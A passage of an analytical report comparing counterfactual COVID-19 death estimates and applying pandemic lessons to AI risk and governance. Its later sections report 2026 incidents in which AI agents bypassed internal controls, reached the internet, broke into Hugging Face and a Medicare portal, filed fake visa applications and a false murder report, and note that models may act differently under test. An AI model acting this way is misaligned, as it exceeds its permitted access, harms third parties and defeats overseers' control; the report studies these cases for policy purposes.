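| Upper-middle | 1.94 | 1.70 |
| Lower-middle | 4.80 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.26 | 0.41 |

An earlier vaccination start saves the most lives in lower-middle-income countries because Delta reached many of them before vaccines did. India began vaccinating on 16 January 2021. If it had started 232 days earlier, about half of its adults would have had two doses when the Delta wave hit that April, a level it actually reached in December. High-income countries gain less because vaccines had already averted most of the deaths they could avert there. Starting sooner does little good in low-income countries because their populations are young and their campaigns reached only 3.6% of people in a year.

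Barnsley and colleagues also simulated better delivery. In this scenario, every country starts vaccinating on 20 April 2020 and never runs out of doses, and stronger health services and fairer distribution bring coverage to 40% everywhere within a year. Adding these improvements to the earlier vaccine raises the total to 11.01 million deaths averted.

Governments with vaccines would probably have lifted restrictions sooner, which Watson and colleagues had not accounted for. In the fastest reopening the team tested, rich countries end all restrictions over two months once they have vaccinated 80% of adults, and other countries do so once they have vaccinated 80% of people over 60. In a slower version, schools reopen first and the other restrictions end over the next six months.

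| Deaths averted (millions) | Earlier vaccine only | Earlier vaccine and better delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions stay as they were | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Restrictions end slowly, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Restrictions end within two months | 5.76 | 9.20 |

The lower rows are more believable than the first. Combining an earlier vaccine with a quick lifting of restrictions would save about 2.6 million fewer lives than the earlier vaccine alone, but the average country would have 70 fewer days of restrictions and about five more weeks of fully open schools.

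All these figures assume vaccine factories that did not exist. In the simulation, people have received about 8.3 billion doses by 20 April 2021, 232 days earlier than in reality. Some of the benefit of a faster vaccine therefore comes from paying for production much earlier, which is a decision governments make.

CEPI funded this study of its own goal, the 100 Days Mission, and one of the researchers, Azra Ghani, was an unpaid member of a CEPI advisory board. The team reports that it had full freedom over the design. Van Elsland's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* quotes CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, as saying the findings should "supercharge global commitments" to the mission. The funding matters mainly for what the team chose to study, because it never simulated better delivery without an earlier vaccine.

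A tested vaccine was out of reach in April 2020, so the 8.33 million deaths were not the result of a failure that year. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent work from CEPI, which found that existing methods are unlikely to produce a vaccine in under 250 days. Most of the deaths therefore resulted from a technical limit.

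### A week's delay in March 2020

Late lockdowns are a clearer case of failure, because other governments acted sooner on the same information. Nine European countries had locked down by 16 March 2020, a week before Britain did (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*).

The figure of 23,000 deaths that Hallett cites comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which fitted a model of England's epidemic to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. The model puts the first wave at 48,600 deaths by 1 July 2020. It estimates that locking down a week before 23 March would have reduced the toll by 23,000 to 25,600. The 95% interval for that lower toll runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could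 have saved as few as 10,000 lives or as many as 33,000. Locking down a week after 23 March would have raised the toll by about 84,000 to 132,800.

The summary of Hallett's report said modelling had "established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths by 48%. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, objected in a letter titled *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It said that "established" overstated how certain the result was and that the summary misdescribed what the modellers had changed. Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence to the inquiry, confirmed to the regulator that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The regulator did not question Hallett's conclusions about timing.

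In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepts that "established" was "too definitive" and promises stricter checks on statistics in later summaries. He notes that the main report used more careful language and that Hallett relied on all the evidence, not on one model. He replies that Knock's paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear and that the clarification "does not change the position".

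The clarification matters more than Connah acknowledges. Arnold and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day before any restrictions and 6% a day under voluntary distancing, then fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. A week of growth at 21% a day multiplies cases by 3.8 (1.21⁷), so starting both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier would have left about a quarter as many cases. Starting only the lockdown a week earlier would have removed a week of growth at 6% a day, which multiplies cases by 1.5, and would have cut later infections by about a third. Much of the 23,000 is therefore due to earlier advice. This is consistent with Hallett's view that milder measures might have been enough if they had come sooner, but not with the sentence in her summary.

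Arnold and colleagues estimate that earlier measures would have averted 34,000 deaths by 1 June, and that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69. They used a much simpler method than Knock's team, so the broad conclusion does not depend on one model. But they assume that the ratio of deaths to confirmed cases would have stayed the same, and that the measures caused every change in the epidemic's growth, though people who were already frightened in mid-March may have changed their behaviour without being told to.

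*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimated how the spread of the virus changed in each county after 15 March, then simulated the same changes starting a week earlier, on 8 March. In the model, acting one week earlier led to 32,335 fewer deaths by 3 May 2020, a 49% reduction, and acting two weeks earlier led to 59,351 fewer. These are the published figures, which appear in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*; an early version, reported by Michigan Public that May, gave roughly 36,000 fewer deaths for the one-week change. More than half of the 32,335 were in the New York area, where the virus was furthest ahead.

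In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health criticised the early version of Pei and colleagues' study for treating all control measures as one package, and thought the results applied mainly to dense cities. Pei and colleagues call their own assumptions idealised. On 8 March few Americans knew anyone who had been ill, so they might not have obeyed restrictions as readily as they did a week later.

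*Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19* gives a similar proportion for Italy, where an earlier lockdown would have averted about 12,800 deaths by 3 May, or 44%.

All four studies end by early summer. If an earlier lockdown had saved someone in April 2020, that person would still have had to avoid the virus until a vaccine arrived, which in England meant surviving the winter wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. The BBC notes that Hallett's report does not claim that Britain's total of 227,000 deaths would have been lower.

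Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) took this doubt further in *Estimating and Forecasting Disease Scenarios for COVID-19 with an SIR Model*. They found no consistent answer to whether earlier measures reduce deaths in the long run. In Pennsylvania, a week's delay greatly raised the final toll in one scenario and greatly lowered it in another. Without a vaccine, an epidemic that reaches herd immunity while many people are contagious will infect many more as it declines. An early lockdown can leave so many people susceptible that the later peak is higher. They wrote in June 2020, when nobody knew whether a vaccine would work. Vaccines weakened their argument, because postponing an infection until 2021 often meant preventing a death.

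### The estimates side by side

| Study | Change imagined | Place | Period | Deaths averted | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnsley and colleagues | Vaccination starts 232 days earlier | 180 countries and territories, without China | To end of 2021 | 8.33 million | Factories are ready 232 days earlier and restrictions do not change |
| Barnsley and colleagues | The same, with better delivery | The same | To end of 2021 | 11.01 million | No country ever runs out of doses |
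| Watson and colleagues | Every country vaccinates at least 40% of people | 185 countries and territories, without China | December 2020 to December 2021 | 599,300 | Health services can deliver the extra doses |
| Moore and colleagues | Countries pool all their vaccines | 152 countries | 2021 | 1.3 million | Fewer infections delay new variants |
| Pei and colleagues | Control measures start a week earlier | United States | To 3 May 2020 | 32,335 | People comply just as well a week sooner |
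| Knock and colleagues | Advice and lockdown both come a week earlier | England | To 1 July 2020 | 23,000 | Later waves do not cancel the gain |
| Arnold and colleagues | Advice and lockdown both come a week earlier | England | To 1 June 2020 | 34,000 | The measures caused every change in growth |
| KFF and the Peterson Center | Every adult takes a vaccine | United States | June 2021 to March 2022 | 234,000 | Nobody refuses |
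| Zhong and colleagues | States keep vaccinating at their peak rate | United States | January 2021 to April 2022 | 318,981 | Demand never slows |

Adding up the rows would count some deaths more than once. A woman who died in Lagos in August 2021 might have lived if vaccines had come sooner or if rich countries had shared them, so her death is included in the totals for both changes. Suppose 100 people die, an earlier vaccine would have saved 60 of them, and fairer sharing would have saved 50. The sum is 110, more than the number who died. If sharing would have saved half of the 40 people the earlier vaccine would not have saved, the two changes together would have saved 80.

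The sum can also be too low because it leaves out people who could have been saved only by two changes at once, such as an early vaccine and a clinic to give it. The rows also use different counts of the dead. Pei and colleagues used reported deaths, while Barnsley and colleagues used excess deaths, which they took from a statistical model for countries without good records.

Comparing rows for one country is safer. England has about 56 million people, so at the average rate for high-income countries, a vaccine 232 days earlier would have averted about 62,000 deaths there, or roughly 270 for each day gained. Acting a week earlier in March 2020 would have averted 23,000 deaths, or about 3,300 for each day. Even if later waves had cancelled half of that benefit, each day gained by ministers that month would have averted several times as many deaths as a day gained by vaccine developers, though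 developers had far more days to gain.

At the same average rate, the earlier vaccine would have averted about 360,000 deaths in the United States, more than the 234,000 that full vaccination could have prevented. The ranking is less clear if one counts only what people could have achieved at the time. Governments could probably have brought vaccines forward by six to eight weeks, about a fifth of the 232 days, saving perhaps 65,000 to 90,000 Americans. Better policy on uptake and acting a week earlier in March could each have saved tens of thousands, so none of the three was clearly the binding constraint.

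In low-income countries, by contrast, better delivery was the more useful improvement actually available. A vaccine in 100 days would have averted 260,000 deaths there, but nobody could have produced one that quickly. Watson and colleagues' figures imply that vaccinating 40% of people with the existing vaccines, on their actual timetable, would have averted about 200,000 deaths, and the world had enough doses to do that.

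### Dividing the credit between speed and delivery

The share of the 11.01 million deaths attributed to slow vaccine development depends on whether faster development or better delivery is counted first. If faster development is counted first, its share is 8.33 million deaths, and better delivery accounts for the remaining 2.68 million. If better delivery is counted first, its share is only the deaths it could have prevented with vaccines that arrived in December 2020.

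Barnsley and colleagues did not calculate that number. A rough substitute is the 0.6 million that Watson and colleagues estimate for 40% coverage in every country. Speed then accounts for the other 10.41 million. Neither order is more correct, so a fair method is to average the results from both. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who proposed it for dividing the gains from cooperation.

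| Deaths averted (millions) | Credit to speed | Credit to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Speed counted first | 8.33 | 2.68 |
| Delivery counted first | 10.41 | 0.60 |
| Average | 9.37 | 1.64 |

Speed accounts for most of the effect whichever factor is counted first. This seems to strongly support the view that technology was the constraint, but only if technical limits determined how long it took to develop a vaccine.

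Trials, preparation for them and regulatory review took up all but the last six of the 232 days from 20 April to 8 December 2020. If governments should have allowed vaccination before the large trials had finished, the 128 days of large trials and review count as an institutional delay. Assuming each day accounts for an equal share of the 9.37 million deaths, 5.2 million of them would then be attributed to institutions instead of technology.

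| What counts as institutional | Institutions (millions) | Technology (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Delivery and six to eight weeks of avoidable delay | 3.3 to 3.9 | 7.1 to 7.7 |
| Delivery, large trials and review | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Delivery, all trials and review | 10.8 | 0.2 |

The share of deaths attributed to institutional failure ranges from 15% to 98%, even with the same model and the same deaths. People who disagree about what limited the response may therefore agree on all the underlying numbers and disagree only about whether to count a trial as a way of acquiring knowledge or as a rule that officials chose to impose.

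The second row is the most defensible. The third has some support, since China and Russia used vaccines before large trials had finished. But very few doses were available in the summer of 2020, so skipping the large trials would have brought forward the first injections but not the mass campaign that averts most of the deaths in the simulation. The last row would require vaccinating billions of people before anyone knew which dose was safe.

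Dividing the deaths equally among the days is crude. A vaccine six weeks earlier would have arrived just before a deadly winter in Europe and North America, so each day of delay in those weeks may have caused more deaths than average. Building factories early also contributed to the speed. Both points suggest that the share for institutions should be somewhat larger than in the second row, though probably still less than half.

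### Whether the constraints are complements

Many researchers think it is a mistake to rank the constraints, because each improvement is worth more when the others are in place. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, notes that more than 6 million people would still have died by the end of 2021 if CEPI's goal had been met. He wants vaccines as a way out of a pandemic, and a better early response so that more people survive until the vaccines arrive.

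Speed and delivery are complements if together they avert more deaths than the sum of what each averts alone. On the figures above, they avert 11.01 million together, about 2.1 million more than the sum of 8.33 million for speed and 0.6 million for delivery. But the 0.6 million comes from a different simulation with less ambitious delivery. Speed and delivery are still complements if better delivery alone would have averted fewer than 2.68 million deaths, the difference between 11.01 million and 8.33 million. Moore and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 million for full sharing is well below that. Bell and colleagues' 5.2 million is above it and would make speed and delivery substitutes, meaning that each reduces the value of the other. Bell and colleagues used the weakest method of the three, so speed and delivery were probably complements.

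Whittaker and colleagues provide a better test because they vary several factors within the same model. They imagine a vaccine that partly protects against a whole group of coronaviruses and is stockpiled before a new one appears. No such vaccine exists, and researchers had not yet tested people's immune response to a candidate. The simulated vaccine prevents 75% of severe disease but only 35% of infections, and people aged 60 and over receive it while scientists develop a vaccine for the specific virus.

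Vaccines and quarantine work better together at stopping an outbreak at its source. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, vaccinating the contacts of each known case contains the outbreak on its own only if each infected person would otherwise infect no more than 1.5 others and protection begins within two days. Adding quarantine raises the limit to 2 others. Even both measures together would not have been enough in 2020, when the number in England was about 2.8, according to Knock and colleagues.

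Once a virus is spreading widely, vaccines and restrictions become partial substitutes because they prevent some of the same deaths. If a specific vaccine arrives after 250 days and there are no restrictions, the stockpile cuts deaths from 8.6 to 3.85 per 1,000 people, a reduction of 4.75. With a short period of strict restrictions followed by mild ones, it cuts deaths from 7.6 to 3.6, a reduction of 4. A country could instead use the stockpile to shorten restrictions from 136 days to 51 while keeping deaths at the level they would have reached without it.

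Two technical improvements can also be substitutes. The stockpile saves 85 days of restrictions if the specific vaccine arrives after 250 days, but only 4 if it arrives after 100. A research funder confident of meeting the 100-day goal would have much less reason to pay for a stockpile.

In the same model, the vaccine stockpile prevents more deaths when it is delivered faster. With moderate restrictions, it averts 3.8 deaths per 1,000 people if the vaccination campaign takes less than two months, and 2.7 if it takes five. In the strictest scenario, a campaign lasting more than five months prevents no additional deaths, because the specific vaccine has overtaken it.

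Some pandemic defenses are complements and others are partly substitutes, so the claim that everything complements everything else is too strong. Vaccine doses and the staff to give them are complements because each is useless without the other, while a vaccine and a lockdown are partly substitutes because either can protect the same person in the same month. Containment and vaccines were both in New Zealand. Its border controls were worth far more because a vaccine followed, but they worked so well that getting the vaccine 232 days earlier would have saved few lives there by the end of 2021.

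Speed and public trust may work against each other. Heidi Larson, who studies confidence in vaccines, said in a discussion of CEPI's goal that many people already worried that the COVID-19 vaccines had been made too fast. Barnsley and colleagues assume that people would have accepted a vaccine developed in 100 days as readily as one that took almost a year. If a tenth of them had refused the faster vaccine, the loss would have applied both to the extra deaths averted by speed and to the 19.8 million that Watson and colleagues estimate vaccines averted on the actual timetable. A tenth of the combined 28 million is 2.8 million, about a third of the deaths that the extra speed would have averted.

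## Whether the lessons apply to AI

AI safety researchers began drawing lessons from COVID-19 before any vaccine existed. Many hoped that AI would advance gradually enough for society to notice its dangers and correct them in time. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the pandemic gave little support to that hope. Her critics replied that pandemics and AI differ too much for the comparison to hold. A series of AI incidents in 2026 offers some evidence on who was right.

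### Krakovna's argument

Researchers call gradual progress a "slow takeoff". Krakovna used a definition from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would average about 19% a year during those four years (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. People would therefore see large changes before the fastest ones began.

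A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna thought the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS in 2003, but those lessons did not apply well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month of warning from China, and experts had predicted such an outbreak for years, yet most governments did not stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. Many people still compared the disease to flu in March 2020, and anyone who wanted to act sooner risked looking panicky.

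She expected the same with AI. More general systems might differ from earlier ones in ways that make old precautions ineffective, and sceptics might dismiss each advance as not real AI. If governments neglected cheap measures against a familiar danger, they would probably do less about an unfamiliar one. She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

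The British and American records from early 2020 fit her argument, but South Korea's does not. The country changed its testing and tracing laws after the 2015 MERS outbreak, and both changes helped against a different virus five years later. Institutions can therefore learn from a smaller disaster, at least when it happened to them.

### Objections and her answers

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the pandemic had created problems nobody had recent experience with, such as worldwide shortages of supplies. He expected the effects of misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to change greatly as systems became more powerful, but not the underlying causes. If so, developers could study those causes in weak systems and fix them before building strong ones. He also noted that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January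 to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but might be fast enough for a problem that develops over years.

Krakovna answered that shortages of protective equipment were easy to predict. Another commenter listed failures that required no new knowledge to avoid, including the FDA's obstruction of testing and the delay before lockdowns. Shah conceded that these examples undercut his point about new problems, though not his other points.

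Shah's more important claim is that the causes will stay the same, and it depends on how broadly one describes a problem. In one well-known case, researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. A narrow description of that problem applies only to one level of one game. The description "AI systems are sometimes not beneficial to humans" covers everything that could go wrong, but an engineer couldn't use it to decide what to fix. Shah's optimism requires developers to find a description general enough to apply to later systems and specific enough to act on. He and his critics did not settle whether developers would.

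Another objection was that AI's effects would be easier to see. People needed months of data to be sure that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu, but they would notice AI doing much of the economy's work, just as they notice cars in the street. Krakovna agreed, but doubted that noticing this would lead people to foresee much more powerful systems. Someone with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that the worries were overblown. She was not very confident in the analogy overall, and said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly.

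She later added that governments had responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice. But most of the Omicron travel bans came too late to help much, so governments had become faster but had not necessarily chosen better measures.

### A later reading of the pandemic

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a retrospective on the whole pandemic posted on the forum LessWrong, is less gloomy. It recommends predicting the median outcome of a crisis rather than the best or worst. It therefore expects that governments will not ban advanced AI, that nobody will get rid of it once it exists, even after millions of deaths, and that people will get by with partial fixes while politics distorts the facts. It concludes that people in AI safety are too worried about extinction, and that policy is useless for alignment unless governments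 become far more competent.

Much of this argument fits COVID-19. Vaccines were worth having even though their protection faded, and Americans split by party over taking them. The argument's dismissal of policy fits badly, because government decisions accounted for many of the deaths in 2020 and 2021, even on estimates that give technology most of the credit.

A reply to the post points out a deeper problem with the rule of expecting the median outcome, which is that the median is reassuring only if most outcomes are survivable. The reply compares a world with a 1% chance of complete extinction to one with a 97% chance of extinction or something worse. The median outcome is survival in the first world and disaster in the second, and people can't use the rule to find out which world they live in. They can't use evidence from COVID-19 to find out either, because almost everyone who caught it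 survived.

### Where the two hazards differ

| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is a technical fix known to exist? | A vaccine was likely to be possible | Partial fixes exist, but no proven general one |
| Can anyone measure success? | Yes, by counting infections in a trial | Only in part, because tests may miss rare failures |
| Do those who create the hazard profit from it? | No | Yes |
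| How soon does harm become visible? | Within weeks | Often after months, from the developer's records |
| Can one actor protect itself alone? | For a time, at a high cost | Only in part |

In January 2020 nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine, but most people who caught the virus recovered and gained some immunity, which was good evidence that a vaccine could work. Researchers have no comparable evidence that they can make a system far more capable than today's reliably do what its developers intend. They do have partial measures. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports a warning from the research firm IDC that any model can find its way around controls placed in its own context, meaning the text it works from. The chipmaker NVIDIA has launched software that instead watches AI agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permissions. (An agent is an AI system that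 carries out tasks by itself, for example by searching websites and running code.)

This difference changes the value of delay. Containing the virus saved lives mainly because a vaccine arrived before most people were infected. Slowing AI would give researchers more time, but their work might not succeed. However, developers can decline to build a dangerous system, a choice nobody had with the virus. Shah thought that if alignment proved impossible, people could coordinate not to build powerful AI.

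Pfizer could show that its vaccine worked by comparing how many people fell ill in each group of its trial. AI safety researchers can't make a similar comparison for the failures they fear most, because those failures have not happened. Passing many tests does not rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves in none of a million independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be about three in a million, which would produce 3,000 failures in a billion tasks. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when tested. A new version of the model may also need new tests, much as Omicron weakened the evidence from earlier vaccine trials.

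Nobody earned money by spreading the coronavirus, which the LessWrong retrospective calls "essentially pure threat". AI companies, by contrast, sell the systems that create the hazard, and their customers benefit from using them. These incentives make restrictions harder to agree on than lockdowns were, and they give the people who understand a system best a commercial reason to play down its faults. But those people can also change the system or switch it off, which no government could do to the virus.

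New Zealand could protect its people for two years by closing its border. A country can secure its own computers against foreign AI agents, but it cannot supervise how a company abroad trains them. One of Krakovna's commenters thought gradual progress might make this worse, because careful developers would have less of a lead over careless ones and safety measures might shrink it further, so someone would have to restrain the careless developers. The pandemic's most encouraging lesson, that a well-run government could do far better than its neighbours, therefore applies least to AI. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so agreement requires fewer parties than it did in the pandemic, which involved nearly 200 countries.

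### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic later reported that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no general American law required developers to disclose such behaviour at the time.

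An earlier incident in Australia took longer to emerge. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

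| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of test and training runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI a folosit AI ca să scrie emailul*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with other technical staff.

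The last 38 days were a governance delay, since OpenAI knew about the breach and only had to tell someone who would act on it. Much of the first 54 days was probably avoidable too, because OpenAI set up real-time monitoring soon afterwards. By comparison, scientists in southern Africa announced Omicron within about a week of sequencing it.

Slow disclosure is common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 publicly reported AI agent incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, collected by Manifold Security, an AI security company. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. The true median is probably longer, because the list leaves out incidents that companies have not yet disclosed. Another database,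 which ITWeb cites, contains only 30 incidents since 2022. The totals depend heavily on what each list counts, as COVID-19 death totals did where few people were tested.

These cases weaken the objection that AI's effects will be plain to see. In the Medicare case, the evidence of misbehaviour lay in the developer's own records, and nobody else noticed it for almost three months, even though everyone can see that companies use AI. An epidemic that doubles every three days would have grown more than a hundred-million-fold in the 83 days before OpenAI's email. The Medicare breach did not spread like this, so the delay did little harm. The same delay would be much more dangerous with a system that could copy itself or keep gaining access.

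### Whether anyone acted on the warnings

The companies did act. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing in Sydney on 6 October that, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for anything like the break-ins at Australian government sites and found nothing. OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model when tests suggested that the model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. It also set up alarms for forbidden internet use during training and decided to notify victims before it fully understood an incident. Kwon said these changes had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.

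That is real learning, but it improved reporting more clearly than prevention, since the New South Wales breach still happened. In another failure at Anthropic, a test model submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. It had also submitted one in May. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October, that officials had processed none of them, and that the model had compromised no government system. Another incident involved a false murder report to police in Philadelphia.

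Shah's argument works only if companies learn the right general lesson from such cases. Monitoring internet access helps with agents that break into websites. It may not help with a system that pursues its task by some other forbidden means, just as precautions designed for SARS missed people who spread the new virus without symptoms.

Governments moved at about the speed Shah had observed in 2020. On 10 November, 52 days after the news reached the prime minister's office, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will introduce its bill next year. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described reporting as mandatory, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) shows that the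 review only recommended that the government "consider" making it mandatory. The review's full report has not been published.

On 9 October, a day after Anthropic's report to the State Department, the White House's new AI task force said companies must disclose incidents and repair the damage, but it named no penalties. President Trump still opposes what he calls overly burdensome regulation, while more than 20 state attorneys general want Congress to regulate AI urgently.

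Both governments responded before anyone had suffered serious harm, which is a better record than one would expect from Krakovna's argument. But announcing a rule requires little sacrifice. They would face a harder test, one that many governments failed in February 2020, if they had to make large and immediate sacrifices to prevent a harm that had not yet happened.

### Whether disclosure was punished

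South Africa reported Omicron promptly and lost its tourist season. The AI companies also faced negative consequences after their disclosures, but unlike South Africa, they had built what caused the harm. Some of those consequences were responses to the incidents themselves or to late reporting, and neither is a reason to let companies keep quiet.

Australia mainly objected to the delay. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Albanese told Altman OpenAI had taken too long, and that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor and did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal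 penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* says OpenAI is not expected to face penalties, and that the new law should give some protection to companies that report in time.

Anthropic was much quicker to report the visa applications and the false murder report once it had found them. It discovered them in late September and informed the State Department within about two weeks, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force still publicly rebuked the company. Its head, Jay Clayton, demanded "immediate and full transparency", and the task force said it would not tolerate late reports.

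Later that month the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed both companies, and eight states sued OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission wants marketing material, privacy policies and records of incidents, and plans to send demands to other AI companies later. Including other companies matters because investigating only the ones that had come forward would reward those that had not.

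An AI company's incentive to report an incident, like a country's incentive to report a new variant, depends on the chance of getting caught if it stays silent. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company 10 in fines and lost business. If it stays silent, outsiders have a one-in-four chance of finding out, and the company then pays 10 plus a penalty for concealment. Reporting costs less on average only if that penalty exceeds 30, because a quarter of 40 is 10. If companies that report promptly pay only 5, the penalty only has to exceed 10. Protecting companies that report in time, as Australia proposes, therefore reduces the penalty needed to make reporting the less expensive choice.

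The chance that outsiders will discover an AI incident varies greatly. Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own systems, and outside researchers have found other incidents that they attribute to OpenAI's agents. But when a model deceives its testers inside a company's own network, outsiders may have almost no chance of finding out. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

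## Dividing effort between technical and institutional work on AI

Real-time monitoring could have revealed OpenAI's Medicare breach sooner, and a legal duty to report could have meant that Australia learned of it sooner. Monitoring is technical work, as is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Reporting duties, audits, and agreements between companies or countries are institutional work. A funder with a limited budget has to choose between technical and institutional work, and the pandemic provides arguments for both.

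### The case for technical work first

The mRNA vaccines relied on many years of research that no amount of money could have bought in January 2020. Governments set up institutions much faster, with Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and Operation Warp Speed both beginning within months of the outbreak. If AI follows the same pattern, people should spend the years before a crisis on research and count on governments to organise once the danger is clear.

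Rules also depend on technical knowledge. A law can require a developer to show that a model is safe, but if nobody can tell whether the model behaves differently outside a test, the developer cannot comply and an auditor cannot check. A published method can also be used in every country, while a law usually applies only in the place that passed it.

This argument is weak because it assumes that governments can improvise institutions. South Korea tested quickly in 2020 because it had changed its laws after 2015, while Britain failed to build a working test-and-trace system before its first lockdown. AI rules are also slow to take effect. Illinois legislators had passed their AI safety law by June 2026, but its required audits don't start until 2028.

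### The case for institutional work first

Much of the harm in the pandemic occurred because existing tools, such as tests in the United States and vaccines in low-income countries, went unused or arrived late. Something similar happened with AI in 2026, when OpenAI set up real-time monitoring only after the Medicare breach, though it could presumably have done so before.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to leave such tools unused. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, but dropped that pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. The policy still includes evaluations and public safety goals. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that even a company known for safety could not keep a promise to stop while its rivals carried on.

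OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their work anyway. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. This was probably a real sacrifice, because investors were watching Anthropic closely 11 days after its stock market debut. But the pause was voluntary, and Anthropic can decide when to end it.

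Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think voluntary steps are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give outside evaluators employee-like access, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. But he opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

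American rules are weaker than that so far. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord mentions that its measures could later become law.

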